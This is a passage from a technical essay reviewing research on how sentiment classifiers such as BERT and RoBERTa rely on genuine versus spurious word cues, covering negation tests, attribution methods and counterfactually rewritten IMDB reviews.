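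How the scheme categorizes "terrible" depends on the length of the text. In "The acting is terrible", changing the word would probably change the label. A typical negative IMDB review would remain negative without "terrible", because it condemns the film in other words too, and adding the word to a long, enthusiastic review wouldn't make it negative. Both probabilities may therefore be low in long reviews, and the scheme, strictly applied, would put "terrible" in the same category as "Spielberg". Joshi and colleagues don't discuss this case. Their example of something sufficient is a whole statement, "the movie is brilliant".

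The two kinds of spurious word call for different tests. A researcher can replace an irrelevant word and check that the model's output stays the same. Replacing "not" should change the output, so the researcher has to keep it and vary the words around it, which may make the sentences harder for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues show how misleading this can be. They tested RoBERTa on judging whether one sentence implies another, using pairs that share most of their words although neither sentence implies the other. It got 93.6% right on pairs from its usual dataset but only 56.2% on a special test set. Many pairs in that set depend on grammar that is rare in the training data, such as the passive voice, so the poor results may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on shared words.

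Making a model ignore a necessary cue can also be a mistake. In another experiment on sentence pairs, Joshi and colleagues removed information about shared words from RoBERTa's internal vectors, and the model's accuracy fell sharply on pairs where shared words are misleading. Removing information about a meaningless punctuation mark made little difference.

### How much does "love" matter?

Reviewers can use "love" to give their opinion of a film or to describe its plot. IMDB reviews that contain the word are 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive. In *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, Frees and Pollack (2025) estimate that only 2.9 of these points are due to the word itself.

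They use a neural network with two outputs. The first, g, is the predicted probability that a review is positive. Frees and Pollack compare g for each review with and without "love", masking the word where it occurs and putting it at the front where it doesn't. The average difference would be the effect if g were perfectly accurate. Since it isn't, the second output gives each review a weight, α, that corrects for g's errors:

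effect = average of [g(with "love") − g(without "love")] + average of [α × (Y − g)]

Here Y is the true label, 1 or 0. (This α is unrelated to Eisenstein's.) The estimate is valid only under two assumptions, ignorability and overlap. Ignorability requires that, among reviews with the same remaining words, the presence of "love" be unrelated to the labels the reviews would have with it and without it. Overlap requires that any remaining text have some chance of occurring with the word and some chance without it. Frees and Pollack admit that overlap fails, because long reviews are practically unique and the data hardly ever contain the same text both with and without the word.

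They argue that the method works reasonably well anyway. To check it, they inserted an unrelated word such as "cranberry" into some reviews and flipped enough labels to give the word a known effect of 25 or 50 points in either direction. With the training procedure they later used for "love", the average error was between 5 and 13 points, which is larger than the effect of 2.3 to 3.4 points they report for "love". That range comes only from varying one training setting, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty. The true effect could well be zero or several times larger than reported, although the word itself probably accounts for less than the full 18.4 points.

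A small effect is plausible given how people use "love". Frees and Pollack found that most positive snippets in a random sample used it for something other than the film, as in "falls in love" or the title *Love Actually*. One negative reviewer had "loved the original Boogeyman". The method also counts "beloved" and "thriller-lover" as "love". So the 2.9 points are an average over genuine uses, spurious uses and different words that contain the same four letters.

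A genuine cue can have a small effect if other words already determine the label. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this on Kindle reviews in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*. A positive word had an average effect of 55 points in sentences whose other sentiment words were evenly split between positive and negative, but only 24 points where the other positive words outnumbered the negative ones by three. IMDB reviews are much longer than these sentences, so other words may also explain why Frees and Pollack's estimate for "love" is only 2.9 points. An estimate for "terrible" from the same method would make that figure easier to interpret, but they don't give one.

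### Ranking words by necessity and sufficiency

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the size of a word's effect is a poor guide to whether it is genuine, and rank words by a weighted sum of PN and PS instead. To estimate these from data, they assume that a word can push the label in only one direction. Let p₁ be the probability that a text is positive with a certain word, and p₀ the probability without it. For a positive word,

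PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Suppose "The film is excellent" is positive with probability 0.95, and would be positive with probability 0.5 if another word replaced "excellent". The effect is 0.45, the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.47 and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.90. Now suppose the sentence is "The film is excellent and marvelous", which is positive with probability 0.99, or 0.95 if "excellent" is replaced. The effect and PN both fall to 0.04, but PS is still 0.80, because either adjective is enough to make the sentence positive and neither is needed. So only the PS half of the ranking solves the problem that Cheng and colleagues set out to solve.

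The assumption that a word shifts sentiment in only one direction holds for "terrible" in most sentences, but it fails under negation, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. It fails completely for "not", which lowers the sentiment of "good" and raises that of "bad".

Their method treats the top-ranked words as causal and the rest as spurious. It then trains a classifier so that removing spurious words barely changes the classifier's internal vector for a sentence, while removing causal words changes it a lot. (The published formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake.) Accuracy rose from 83.9% to 86.7% for BERT trained on IMDB and tested on SST-2, and from 83.0% to 84.9% for BERT trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDB. A version that used Wang and Culotta's matching got 85.7% and 84.0%, so the more elaborate ranking added about one point in each case.

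These gains don't show that the method puts the cutoff between genuine and spurious words in the right place. In their sensitivity analysis, Cheng and colleagues got the best accuracy by counting the top 20% of candidate words as causal. Wang and Culotta's annotators judged about two thirds of the words they labelled to be genuine. The two studies used different candidate words, but a cutoff chosen for accuracy could easily exclude many words that a person would accept. Cheng and colleagues evaluated the ranking itself against labels that an OpenAI model produced and people checked, so their standard was also a judgement about what words mean.

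### Disagreement about "terrible"

The table applies the four definitions to the six cues. The entries for "horror" and "8/10" are inferences, since none of the four papers discusses them.

| Cue | Wang and Culotta | Gardner and colleagues | Eisenstein | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious | Irrelevant |
| "horror" (genre) | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious | Irrelevant |
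| "not" | Unclear | Spurious | Affects the label | Necessary, not sufficient |
| "love" | Depends on use | Spurious | Depends on use | Depends on use |
| "terrible" | Genuine | Spurious | Affects the label | Depends on length |
| "8/10" | Genuine | Spurious | Affects the label | Close to sufficient |

"Spielberg" and "horror" are spurious cues under all four definitions, so evidence that a model relies on names or genres counts against it whichever definition is used. The definitions differ on sentiment adjectives. Wang and Culotta would let a model use "terrible" freely. Eisenstein would want the model's output to change when the adjective or a negation changes, but not when only a name does. Joshi and colleagues would also want the model to combine "not" with the words around it instead of treating it as a sign of a negative review.

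Gardner and colleagues would require a model given only the word "terrible" to return a probability of 0.5. They ran a similar one-word test on a model trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each label, they compared the fifty words most strongly associated with it with fifty weakly associated ones. The strongly associated words raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 points on average. Gardner and colleagues regard this as a fault. Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument about default assumptions suggests that it would be reasonable for a word like "terrible", provided that the model revises its prediction when it gets the rest of the sentence.

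Ravuru and Srivastava use "spurious" in two senses. Their abstract describes spurious patterns as having no true linguistic or causal relevance to the label, so "terrible" would not count as spurious. Their formal definition includes any attribute that changes the probability of a label in the training data, so "terrible" would count, which is nearly Gardner and colleagues' position. The choice of definition affects how to interpret their finding that removing such words from reviews hardly changes BERT's output. The finding reflects well on BERT if "terrible" is spurious, but if it is genuine, a good classifier ought to use it, and the small effect of removing it needs explaining.

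## What counts as reliance, and how far the models rely on sentiment words

Saying that a model relies on "terrible" can mean at least three things. The weakest is sensitivity, which means that the output would change if someone removed or replaced only that word. Dominance is stronger and means that the word produces the prediction by itself, even when the words around it point the other way. Excess means that the output depends on the word more than the correct label does.

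The sentence "The film is not terrible at all" shows why the difference matters. Most readers would call it positive, if only mildly, and would call the same sentence with "good" negative. Suppose two models return these probabilities of a positive label (the numbers are made up):

| Sentence | Correct label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is not terrible at all | Positive | 0.80 | 0.10 |
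| The film is not good at all | Negative | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Replacing "terrible" with "good" moves A's output by 75 points and B's by 50. A's shift is appropriate, because the correct label changes too. B's output depends mostly on the adjective, and "not" has little effect. If an experiment recorded only the size of the shift, A would appear to rely on "terrible" more than B does, although only B misclassifies the sentences.

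Excess is easy to define for "Spielberg". Replacing the name doesn't change the correct label, so any sizeable change in the output is excessive. Excess is much harder to define for "terrible", because the correct label is either positive or negative, while the output is a probability. If replacing "terrible" shifts the output by 30 points, the label doesn't determine how much of that shift is excessive. Most of the useful evidence on sentiment words therefore concerns sensitivity and dominance.

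### Shuffled sentences

If a few strong words determine a model's predictions, word order should hardly matter. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a more compact variant of BERT), all fine-tuned on SST-2. They took validation sentences of more than three tokens that a model had classified correctly, balanced the two labels, and shuffled the words at random, leaving the final punctuation in place. RoBERTa's set had 804 sentences. One shuffle turned "The film's performances are thrilling" into "'s thrilling film are performances the".

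When single words were shuffled, 84.0% of the predictions stayed correct on average. The share was 88.4% when pairs of adjacent words were shuffled as units, and 90.6% for groups of three. The models' mean confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. A larger version of RoBERTa did about the same, at 83.7% for single words.

Pham and colleagues conclude that most such models behave much like a bag of words, which is somewhat too strong for SST-2. A real bag of words would have kept every prediction, because shuffling doesn't change the word counts, and a model that guessed would have kept about half. The SST-2 result is about two thirds of the way from guessing to a bag of words, so word order did matter for a fair number of sentences. Order matters more when the training task depends on it. The same kinds of models, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, fell to 50.7% after shuffling.

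A shuffled sentence has no correct label, so it is hard to say how a good model should respond. Pham and colleagues think that a model that understood language would do no better than chance. But a person asked to guess the sentiment of "'s thrilling film are performances the" would surely say positive, and Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument about default assumptions would support that guess. The test shows that the words of a typical SST-2 sentence, taken together, are enough for a prediction without their order. It is weaker evidence about dominance, because most sentences don't contain a strong word that the rest of the sentence contradicts.

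Pham and colleagues also swapped two random nouns in each sentence, and 97.8% of the predictions stayed the same. The swap rarely changes whether a review is favourable, so a careful reader would also give mostly the same answers. Pham and colleagues nevertheless count the result against the models, because the swap often changes the sentence's meaning.

In a further experiment, they first trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, and then fine-tuned it on SST-2. This made it more dependent on word order, as its accuracy on shuffled sentences fell from 84.3% to 77.0%, while its average accuracy on ordinary validation sentences hardly changed, from 94.5% to 94.2%. Models can evidently differ a good deal in how much they use word order and still score about the same on the standard test.

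### One word per sentence

Pham and colleagues next asked whether a single word could account for these predictions. They used LIME, a method that hides random subsets of a text's words, records the model's output each time, and scores each word by how much its presence supports the prediction. They applied it to 523 sentences that RoBERTa had classified correctly in all five shuffled versions, then looked up each sentence's highest-scoring word in a dictionary of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words.

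The dictionary contained 300 of the 523 top words. All 174 sentences with a positive top word were positive, and 119 of the 126 with a negative top word were negative. From this, Pham and colleagues estimate that a single word can predict the label of at least 60% of the validation sentences.

The counts don't clearly support that figure. The dictionary gives the right label for 293 of the 523 sentences in this subset (56%), or 34% of all 872 validation sentences. Guessing on the remainder would bring the total to about 66%, but many of those correct labels would be guesses. A larger dictionary gives the right label for 367 of the 523 sentences (70%), though its positive words are less reliable.

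A more serious problem is that LIME chooses the word using the model's prediction, which is correct for every sentence in the subset. In a negative sentence that contains both "great" and "dull", LIME will normally pick "dull" because it supports the prediction. Someone who didn't know the prediction wouldn't know which of the two words to look up. RoBERTa also never received the chosen word by itself. The experiment shows that RoBERTa's predictions usually agree with the ordinary meaning of a prominent word, which is true of any decent sentiment classifier, including one that handles negation perfectly.

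### Why attribution scores are not enough

LIME is one of many methods that produce attribution scores, which estimate how much each word in a text contributed to a prediction. The scores are useful for finding words to test, but they don't establish reliance by themselves, partly because one number per word can't capture how words affect the prediction in combination.

Consider a model that handles negation correctly, and suppose it returns these probabilities of a positive label as someone hides words from it:

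| Visible words | Probability |
|---|---|
| The film is not terrible | 0.80 |
| The film is terrible | 0.02 |
| The film is not | 0.35 |
| The film is | 0.50 |

Adding "terrible" raises the probability by 45 points when "not" is visible and lowers it by 48 when "not" is hidden. A method that averages over the two cases gives "terrible" a score of almost zero, even though the output depends heavily on it, and gives "not" a score of about 0.3. LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original text, so its scores would differ somewhat, but it still gives each word a single score. Two of the four probabilities also come from broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, where the model's behaviour may be fairly arbitrary.

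An attribution score can also overstate the effect of deleting a word. In the earlier example of "excellent and marvelous", deleting "excellent" lowers the probability by only 4 points because "marvelous" is still there. LIME sometimes hides "marvelous" as well, and then "excellent" makes a difference of 45 points. LIME's score for "excellent" is the average of these effects, about 25 points. A researcher could thus find a large attribution score and a negligible effect of deletion for the same word in the same sentence. Both would be correct, because deletion measures the word's effect when the rest of the sentence is intact, while LIME measures its average effect when other words are sometimes hidden too.

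*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) describes a further problem with explanations based on correlations across texts. When a controversial politician's name and harsh adjectives tend to occur in the same news articles, correlation cannot show which of them a classifier uses. The same problem arises with "Seagal" and "terrible" in IMDB reviews.

Attention weights raise similar doubts, and researchers disagree about how much they explain. They show the proportions in which a model mixes information from different words, but a word's vector in a later layer already contains information from its neighbours. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, reports research showing that disabling a language model's internal sentiment signal at tokens such as commas makes the model less accurate. A comma doesn't express an opinion, so the model presumably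 stores information there about the preceding words. A high score for a comma could therefore easily be misread as reliance on punctuation.

Intervening on the model can strengthen this kind of evidence. In a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, Pham and colleagues found that 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads matched similar words in the two texts. Switching off those 15 heads lowered accuracy on previously correct examples from 100% to 76%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97%. They report no comparable experiment for their single-word result on SST-2.

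### Sentiment words against their context

A test for dominance needs sentences in which the strongest word suggests the wrong label. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) used templates to write many such sentences as part of CheckList, a tool for testing language models one ability at a time. They tested three commercial sentiment services in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2. They counted a probability between one third and two thirds from the SST-2 models as neutral, and they accepted either a positive or a neutral label for a negated criticism such as "not poor".

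The table gives the percentage of sentences of each kind that a system got wrong.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That cabin crew is extraordinary. | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| The food is not poor. | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
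| Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No. | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional. | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |

The first row is good evidence that BERT and RoBERTa use sentiment words. Its test sentences contain little else that could indicate the label, and both models almost always classify them correctly, whether the word is positive or negative. The sentences are about airlines, although the models' labelled training data was about films.

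BERT seems to have failed in the third row because "awful" outweighed the negation, but it may instead have counted "wasn't" as another sign of a negative review. Negation words are more common in negative reviews, as Eisenstein's example of softened criticism would predict. The fourth row is harder to explain this way, because the correct label there is negative. Treating negation as a negative sign would have helped, yet BERT still failed on 74% of the sentences. "Great" probably outweighed "I wouldn't say" in many of them, though an undecided output also counted as a failure.

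The constructions are also unusual. Few people write "given it's a Tuesday" in the middle of a complaint, and a model might miss the negation only because it has rarely seen one so far from the word it applies to. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) warns that such challenge sets confuse reliance on a misleading cue with failure to use unfamiliar ones. RoBERTa's poor results on Joshi and colleagues' test set of sentence pairs could also have had either cause.

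Both SST-2 models did well on negations in real reviews. About 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain a negation, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that BERT classified 91.5% of these correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%, each only about a point below its overall accuracy. Most of these negations are probably simple, such as "not funny", or occur in sentences with other clues. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the ordinary test doesn't reveal a weakness the models do have, and the template results support them. However, each failure rate applies to a particular template, so BERT's 74% rate on one template doesn't mean that it misreads anything like 74% of the negated praise in real reviews.

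The table omits negated neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", on which BERT failed 98.4% of the time and RoBERTa 95.4%. Negation alone can't explain these failures, because BERT also failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences without negation, and RoBERTa on 81.8%. SST-2 has no neutral label, so the models had never learned to give a neutral answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested for excess, by changing names in real tweets about airlines. They counted a failure if the prediction changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. Changing a person's name caused failures in 6.6% of cases for BERT and 2.4% for RoBERTa, and changing a place name caused them in 7.6% and 6.4%. But adding a random web address or user name caused failures in 11.4% and 7.4%, so the models may have been generally unstable on tweets rather than reliant on names. First names like "Sharon" and "Erin"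 also have no obvious link to the verdict on a film, so we can learn very little from these results about reliance on "Spielberg".

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The models that Pham and Ribeiro tested are old, and RoBERTa's lead over BERT suggests that better pretraining helps with negation. Newer research is mixed, and much of it concerns other tasks. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* that smaller text encoders, such as BERT, still don't capture negation properly. They improved a BERT-based model considerably by training it on varied examples of negation and hedging from large language models. If extra examples can fix much of the problem, at least part of it comes from gaps in the training data.

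Large language models can make the same kind of error for a different reason. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied questions involving negation in the open-weight models Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models often answered wrongly, as if the negation were missing, even though some of their internal components processed it correctly. Attention in the late layers promoted a simple shortcut that overrode those components, and disabling that attention greatly improved the answers. The questions weren't about sentiment, but the finding shows that a wrong answer on "not terrible" would not prove that a model had failed to register "not".

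Language models also appear to combine negation with its context systematically. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) reports that their judgements about whether one sentence follows from another largely fit a rule based on whether the sentences describe the same event and whether negation gives them the same or opposite polarity. A model that relied mainly on single words would not follow this rule.

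*Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) tested how well language models judge the sentiment of culturally specific messages, many of them not in English. Reversing the sentiment by changing the tone, emoji or phrasing lowered the F1 score of some open-weight models by up to 0.47. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with coverage.) A drop that large could mean that the models follow surface cues and miss the reversal, but it could also reflect weak knowledge of the languages, so the result is not a good guide to English movie reviews.

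*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) found that language models' labels matched human labels on 92.25% to 95.25% of statements from movie reviews. Most of the disagreements involved mixed sentiment. For example, a person labelled "light, cute and forgettable" positive, while GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini labelled it negative. In both models' explanations, "forgettable" outweighed the mild praise. A bag-of-words model that counted positive and negative words might well have matched the human label, because "light" and "cute" outnumber "forgettable".

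The models weren't clearly wrong here, so the example can't show excessive reliance. Their explanations also don't show which words determined their answers. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, so it can give a sensible account of "forgettable" whether or not that word determined its answer. To find out, researchers would have to replace the word and see whether the label changed.

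### Deleting the adjectives

Feder and colleagues came closest to measuring how much a review classifier depends on sentiment words in general. They took reviews of films and other products and deleted every word that an automatic tagger identified as an adjective, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". They compared a BERT-based classifier's outputs on the original and edited reviews.

The reported effect was 0.397, with a confidence interval from 0.377 to 0.417. This figure is the sum of the absolute changes in both labels' probabilities. Since one probability falls by as much as the other rises, each shifted by about half that amount on average, or 20 percentage points up or down.

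This is strong evidence of sensitivity, but only to adjectives as a group. The movie reviews had about 14 adjectives for every 100 other words, so deleting them would remove nearly 30 words from a review of IMDB's average length. Some of these, like "Italian" or "second", express no sentiment, while sentiment words that aren't adjectives, like "masterpiece", "hate" and "badly", remain in the text. Deleting so many words can also leave ungrammatical sentences, as Feder and colleagues acknowledge, and bad grammar alone might change the output.

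Deleting the adjective can change the correct label, so the 20 points don't show a fault. Once "lovely" is gone, "It's a table" expresses no opinion, and a good classifier should become much less certain. The experiment also can't detect dominance, because it never tests an adjective whose sentiment conflicts with its context.

Feder and colleagues compare their result for adjectives, 0.397, with a simple correlational measure, the difference in average output between texts with and without the feature. That measure gave only 0.01. Part of the gap arises because reviewers use adjectives both to praise and to condemn, so upward and downward effects cancel in a difference of averages, whereas 0.397 is the average size of the changes regardless of direction. The comparison is still a useful warning that a cue can strongly affect a model's output and yet show almost no overall correlation with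 it.

Many features of a text, such as its topic, can't be removed by deleting words, so Feder and colleagues also developed an indirect method. They trained BERT further to make it worse at guessing whether a hidden word was an adjective, while it continued to learn about other parts of speech. They then trained a second classifier on this altered BERT and compared its outputs with those of the original classifier. The estimated effect was 0.385, close to the 0.397 from deletion. Both figures are averages, so the two methods may not have changed the predictions for the same reviews.

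Ravuru and Srivastava found much smaller shifts when they edited out one pattern of sentiment words at a time. The mean absolute shift was 0.67 points over eight patterns on IMDB, about a thirtieth of the 20-point average that Feder and colleagues found, and 0.26 points over five patterns on SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava concluded that BERT had learned to ignore these associations. But a classifier that uses sentiment words heavily could produce both results, because their edits were meant to preserve the review's verdict and left its other sentiment words in place, whereas Feder and colleagues removed most of the adjectives that could have expressed the verdict.

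## Reliance on words that express no sentiment

Excess reliance is easier to define for words like "horror" and "Spielberg" than for sentiment words, but ordinary reviews rarely reveal it, because these words usually favour the same label as the sentiment words around them. Researchers have looked for it in two ways, both using models trained on ordinary reviews. They have reversed the verdict of a review while leaving its neutral words in place, and they have searched the vocabulary for neutral words that a model treats as important.

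### Reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite IMDB reviews so that negative ones became positive and positive ones became negative. They left out the longest fifth of the reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest. Workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. After rejecting bad rewrites, they had 2,440 pairs of an original and a rewritten review, and kept 488 for testing.

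Many workers swapped adjectives, but some were more inventive. One changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put quotation marks around "realistic" to make it sarcastic. Two workers edited each review, and of the places that at least one of them changed, both changed only about a quarter on average. The overlap was 42% for the shortest reviews and 16% for the longest. A long review evidently doesn't have one fixed set of words that determines its label.

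These label-flipping edits reverse the association between the label and any word that the workers leave unchanged. Suppose 60 of 100 reviews that mention "horror" are negative. After rewriting, 60 of the 100 are positive. Treating "horror" as a sign of a negative review therefore makes a model more accurate on the originals and less accurate on the rewritten versions.

The table gives the accuracy of four models on the original test reviews and then on the rewritten ones. The SVM (support vector machine), like naive Bayes, is a bag-of-words method. The Bi-LSTM is a neural network that reads the words in order, both forwards and backwards, but unlike BERT it was not first trained on general text.

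| Training reviews | Naive Bayes | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 74.9 / 47.3 | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 rewritten | 50.9 / 88.7 | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400 originals | 82.4 / 48.2 | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 1,707 of each | 86.1 / 91.2 | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 84.3 / 42.8 | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |

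When trained only on original reviews, the simpler models do little better than guessing on rewritten ones. Naive Bayes does clearly worse than guessing after training on 19,000 originals, so the words that workers left unchanged must often have outweighed the words they added. BERT's accuracy is only four or five points lower on the rewritten reviews.

Genre words were among the SVM's strongest features, with "horror" counting towards a negative label and "romantic" towards a positive one. Many words with no obvious connection to quality also counted, such as "my" and "will" on the positive side and "jesus", "script" and "minutes" on the negative side. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the SVM on original and rewritten reviews together, these words stopped predicting the label. They attribute this to workers never editing these words. That is slightly exaggerated, since "even" is on both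 their list of irrelevant words and their list of the words that workers removed most often. But it is broadly right for "horror", which appears equally often with both labels if every review that contains it also has a reversed version that keeps the word.

In a more direct experiment, they deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews and trained models on what remained, which should in principle fit either label. The SVM, naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM still got between 58% and 60% of the ordinary test reviews right. With 488 test reviews, that is more than three standard errors above chance, so the leftover text carries some information about the label, and these three models learn it. BERT got 49%, no better than guessing. But the leftover text isn't purely neutral. Two workers rarely edited the same places, so each must often have left sentiment words that the other would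 have changed.

### Two reasons for failing on a rewritten review

Kaushik and colleagues take the poor results on rewritten reviews as evidence that models rely on spurious cues. The inference is easiest to check for a bag-of-words model, because its logit is a sum. Let u be the contribution of the words that the worker left alone, including the constant, and let e be the contribution of the words that the worker put in. The logit for the rewritten review is

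z = u + e

If a negative review has been edited to be positive, the model classifies it correctly only when e is greater than −u. It can fail because u is strongly negative, perhaps due to the word "horror", or because e is too small, which only requires the model to give the new words too little weight.

It can be hard to tell whether a classifier made an error because it relied on a spurious word or because it gave too little weight to a sentiment word. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a logistic regression that classified "Really good movie" as negative. It gave "good" a weight of 0.231 and "movie" a weight of −0.236. Reviewers in this dataset who write "film" tend to give higher ratings than those who write "movie". After retraining on additional data, the weights were 0.714 and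 0.028. Considering only these two words, either change by itself would have corrected the prediction, so the original error was due as much to the low weight of "good" as to the spurious weight of "movie".

A bag-of-words model can misclassify some rewritten reviews even if it has no spurious weights, because it ignores word order. A model that rightly relies on "fantastic" will probably still classify a review of a film that "is supposed to be fantastic" as positive. To cancel the praise, "supposed" would need a large negative weight, which would be wrong in most other reviews.

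Wang and Culotta also measured how much each reason contributed. Their method automatically creates reversed reviews by replacing words with antonyms and reversing the label. It finds the words to replace by matching contexts, as in their study of genuine and spurious words, but only between texts with opposite labels, such as "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film". With the strictest matching, it picked 32 words in the movie reviews, and human annotators agreed that 27 of them affect the sentiment.

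Adding these reviews to the training data raised the logistic regression's accuracy on the crowd workers' rewritten reviews from 61.5% to 74.4%, but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 81.6% to 74.2%. With a list of 282 words chosen by people instead, accuracy on the rewritten reviews was 85.7%, nearly as high as the 86.9% from training on the crowd workers' own rewrites.

Wang and Culotta then took the reviews that the original model had misclassified and the retrained one got right, and added up how the weights had changed. In full-length IMDB reviews, words that affect the sentiment gained 1.89 per review in absolute weight, while all other (neutral) words together lost 0.73, so sentiment words accounted for about 72% of the total change. In single sentences from the same reviews, sentiment words gained 0.44 and neutral words lost 0.63, so neutral words accounted for more than half.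 The average neutral word's weight hardly changed in either case, but the changes added up because there are so many neutral words.

This is good evidence that both reasons matter for logistic regression, and that too little weight on sentiment words is the main one in long reviews. This may not apply to BERT, which has no fixed weight for each word.

In 2020, Gardner and other researchers published contrast sets, which are small test sets made by researchers who know a task well and edit existing examples so that the correct label changes. Their IMDB set starts from the same 488 test reviews that the crowd workers rewrote, and it provides some indirect evidence about BERT and RoBERTa.

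Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, used 3,400 original reviews to train a small network on top of a larger version of BERT. Its accuracy was 92.8% on the original test reviews, 88.7% on the crowd workers' versions and 82.4% on the experts' versions. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences from IMDB reviews. Its accuracy on the same three sets was 93.2%, 92.1% and 86.9%.

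Both models lost another five or six points when experts did the rewriting. The films, genres and actors are mostly the same in the two rewritten versions, so they can't explain much of this difference. The experts presumably made subtler changes or left in more of the old criticism. If the style of editing alone can cause a loss of five or six points, RoBERTa could lose one point on the crowd workers' versions without relying on "horror" at all.

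### Unnatural wording

Rewritten reviews may also be hard to classify because they contain phrases that people rarely write. Schmaltz trained a model to distinguish originals from crowd-written versions, and it was right about 80% of the time and almost as accurate on the experts' versions. One expert had turned an "instant classic" into an "instant film". Another had written that people "should go and avoid" a film. A person can understand both phrases, but the ordinary reviews used to train a classifier contain hardly any wording like this.

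Schmaltz tested whether learning this wording could explain the benefit of training on rewritten reviews. He replaced the 1,707 originals in the combined training set with other originals, so that the set no longer contained the source of any rewritten review. If the benefit came from comparing the two versions of a review, most of it should have disappeared. But accuracy on the rewritten test reviews was 95.7%, compared with 96.5% after training on matched pairs and 88.7% after training on originals alone. He concludes that much of the benefit comes from the particular language of the rewrites.

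Another explanation for this result is that the rewritten reviews reverse the associations of neutral words even when their sources are missing. If "horror" leans negative in 1,700 originals and positive in 1,700 rewritten reviews, the associations roughly cancel, whether or not the reviews are matched. The control shows that matching isn't necessary in a small, evenly mixed dataset, but not whether the model learned the new wording or stopped using neutral words.

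Pairing the rewritten reviews with their originals mattered more when Schmaltz started from all 19,000 originals, which greatly outnumber the rewritten reviews. Adding the rewritten reviews raised accuracy from 87.9% to 94.3%, but only to 90.2% when he removed the originals they were based on.

Schmaltz argues that collecting natural reviews from another domain would often be a better use of money than rewriting old ones. Natural reviews don't have the odd phrasing of rewritten ones, and many associations between the label and names or genres disappear without editing. The disadvantage is that too much else changes, which is also a problem with BERT's lower accuracy on tweets.

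Results on other domains are also inconsistent. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT trained on equal numbers of originals and rewritten reviews beat BERT trained on the same number of originals, by 3.6 points on tweets, 4.1 on Yelp and 5.1 on Amazon reviews. In Schmaltz's experiment, the same change in training data lowered accuracy on tweets from 77.8% to 64.2%. A version of his model that ignores capitalisation lost only about two points. He suspects that his model relied on the specific words that workers inserted, few of which appear in tweets with the same capitalisation.

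These gains and losses are hard to attribute to neutral words. Ignoring "horror" can't have helped much on Yelp's business reviews, but ignoring "minutes" or "my" could have, and so could learning sentiment words better.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports less encouraging results for rewritten examples. On the task of judging how two sentences relate, adding rewritten examples helped no more than adding the same number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made models worse on challenge sets. Howard and colleagues cite that result and *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) to support the view that small edits often don't produce robust models.

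One possible reason is that reversing a review also balances the sentiment words that the worker left in place. If a worker makes a negative review positive without deleting "predictable", the word appears with both labels and the model learns to ignore it, even though a reader might find it informative.

Howard and colleagues tried looser rewrites, in which GPT-2, an early language model, wrote a new sentence of the opposite sentiment that kept the main nouns of the original. Adding these sentences to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the experts' reviews from 86.9% to 90.9%. But when they checked 50 of the sentences by hand, only about half had changed sentiment.

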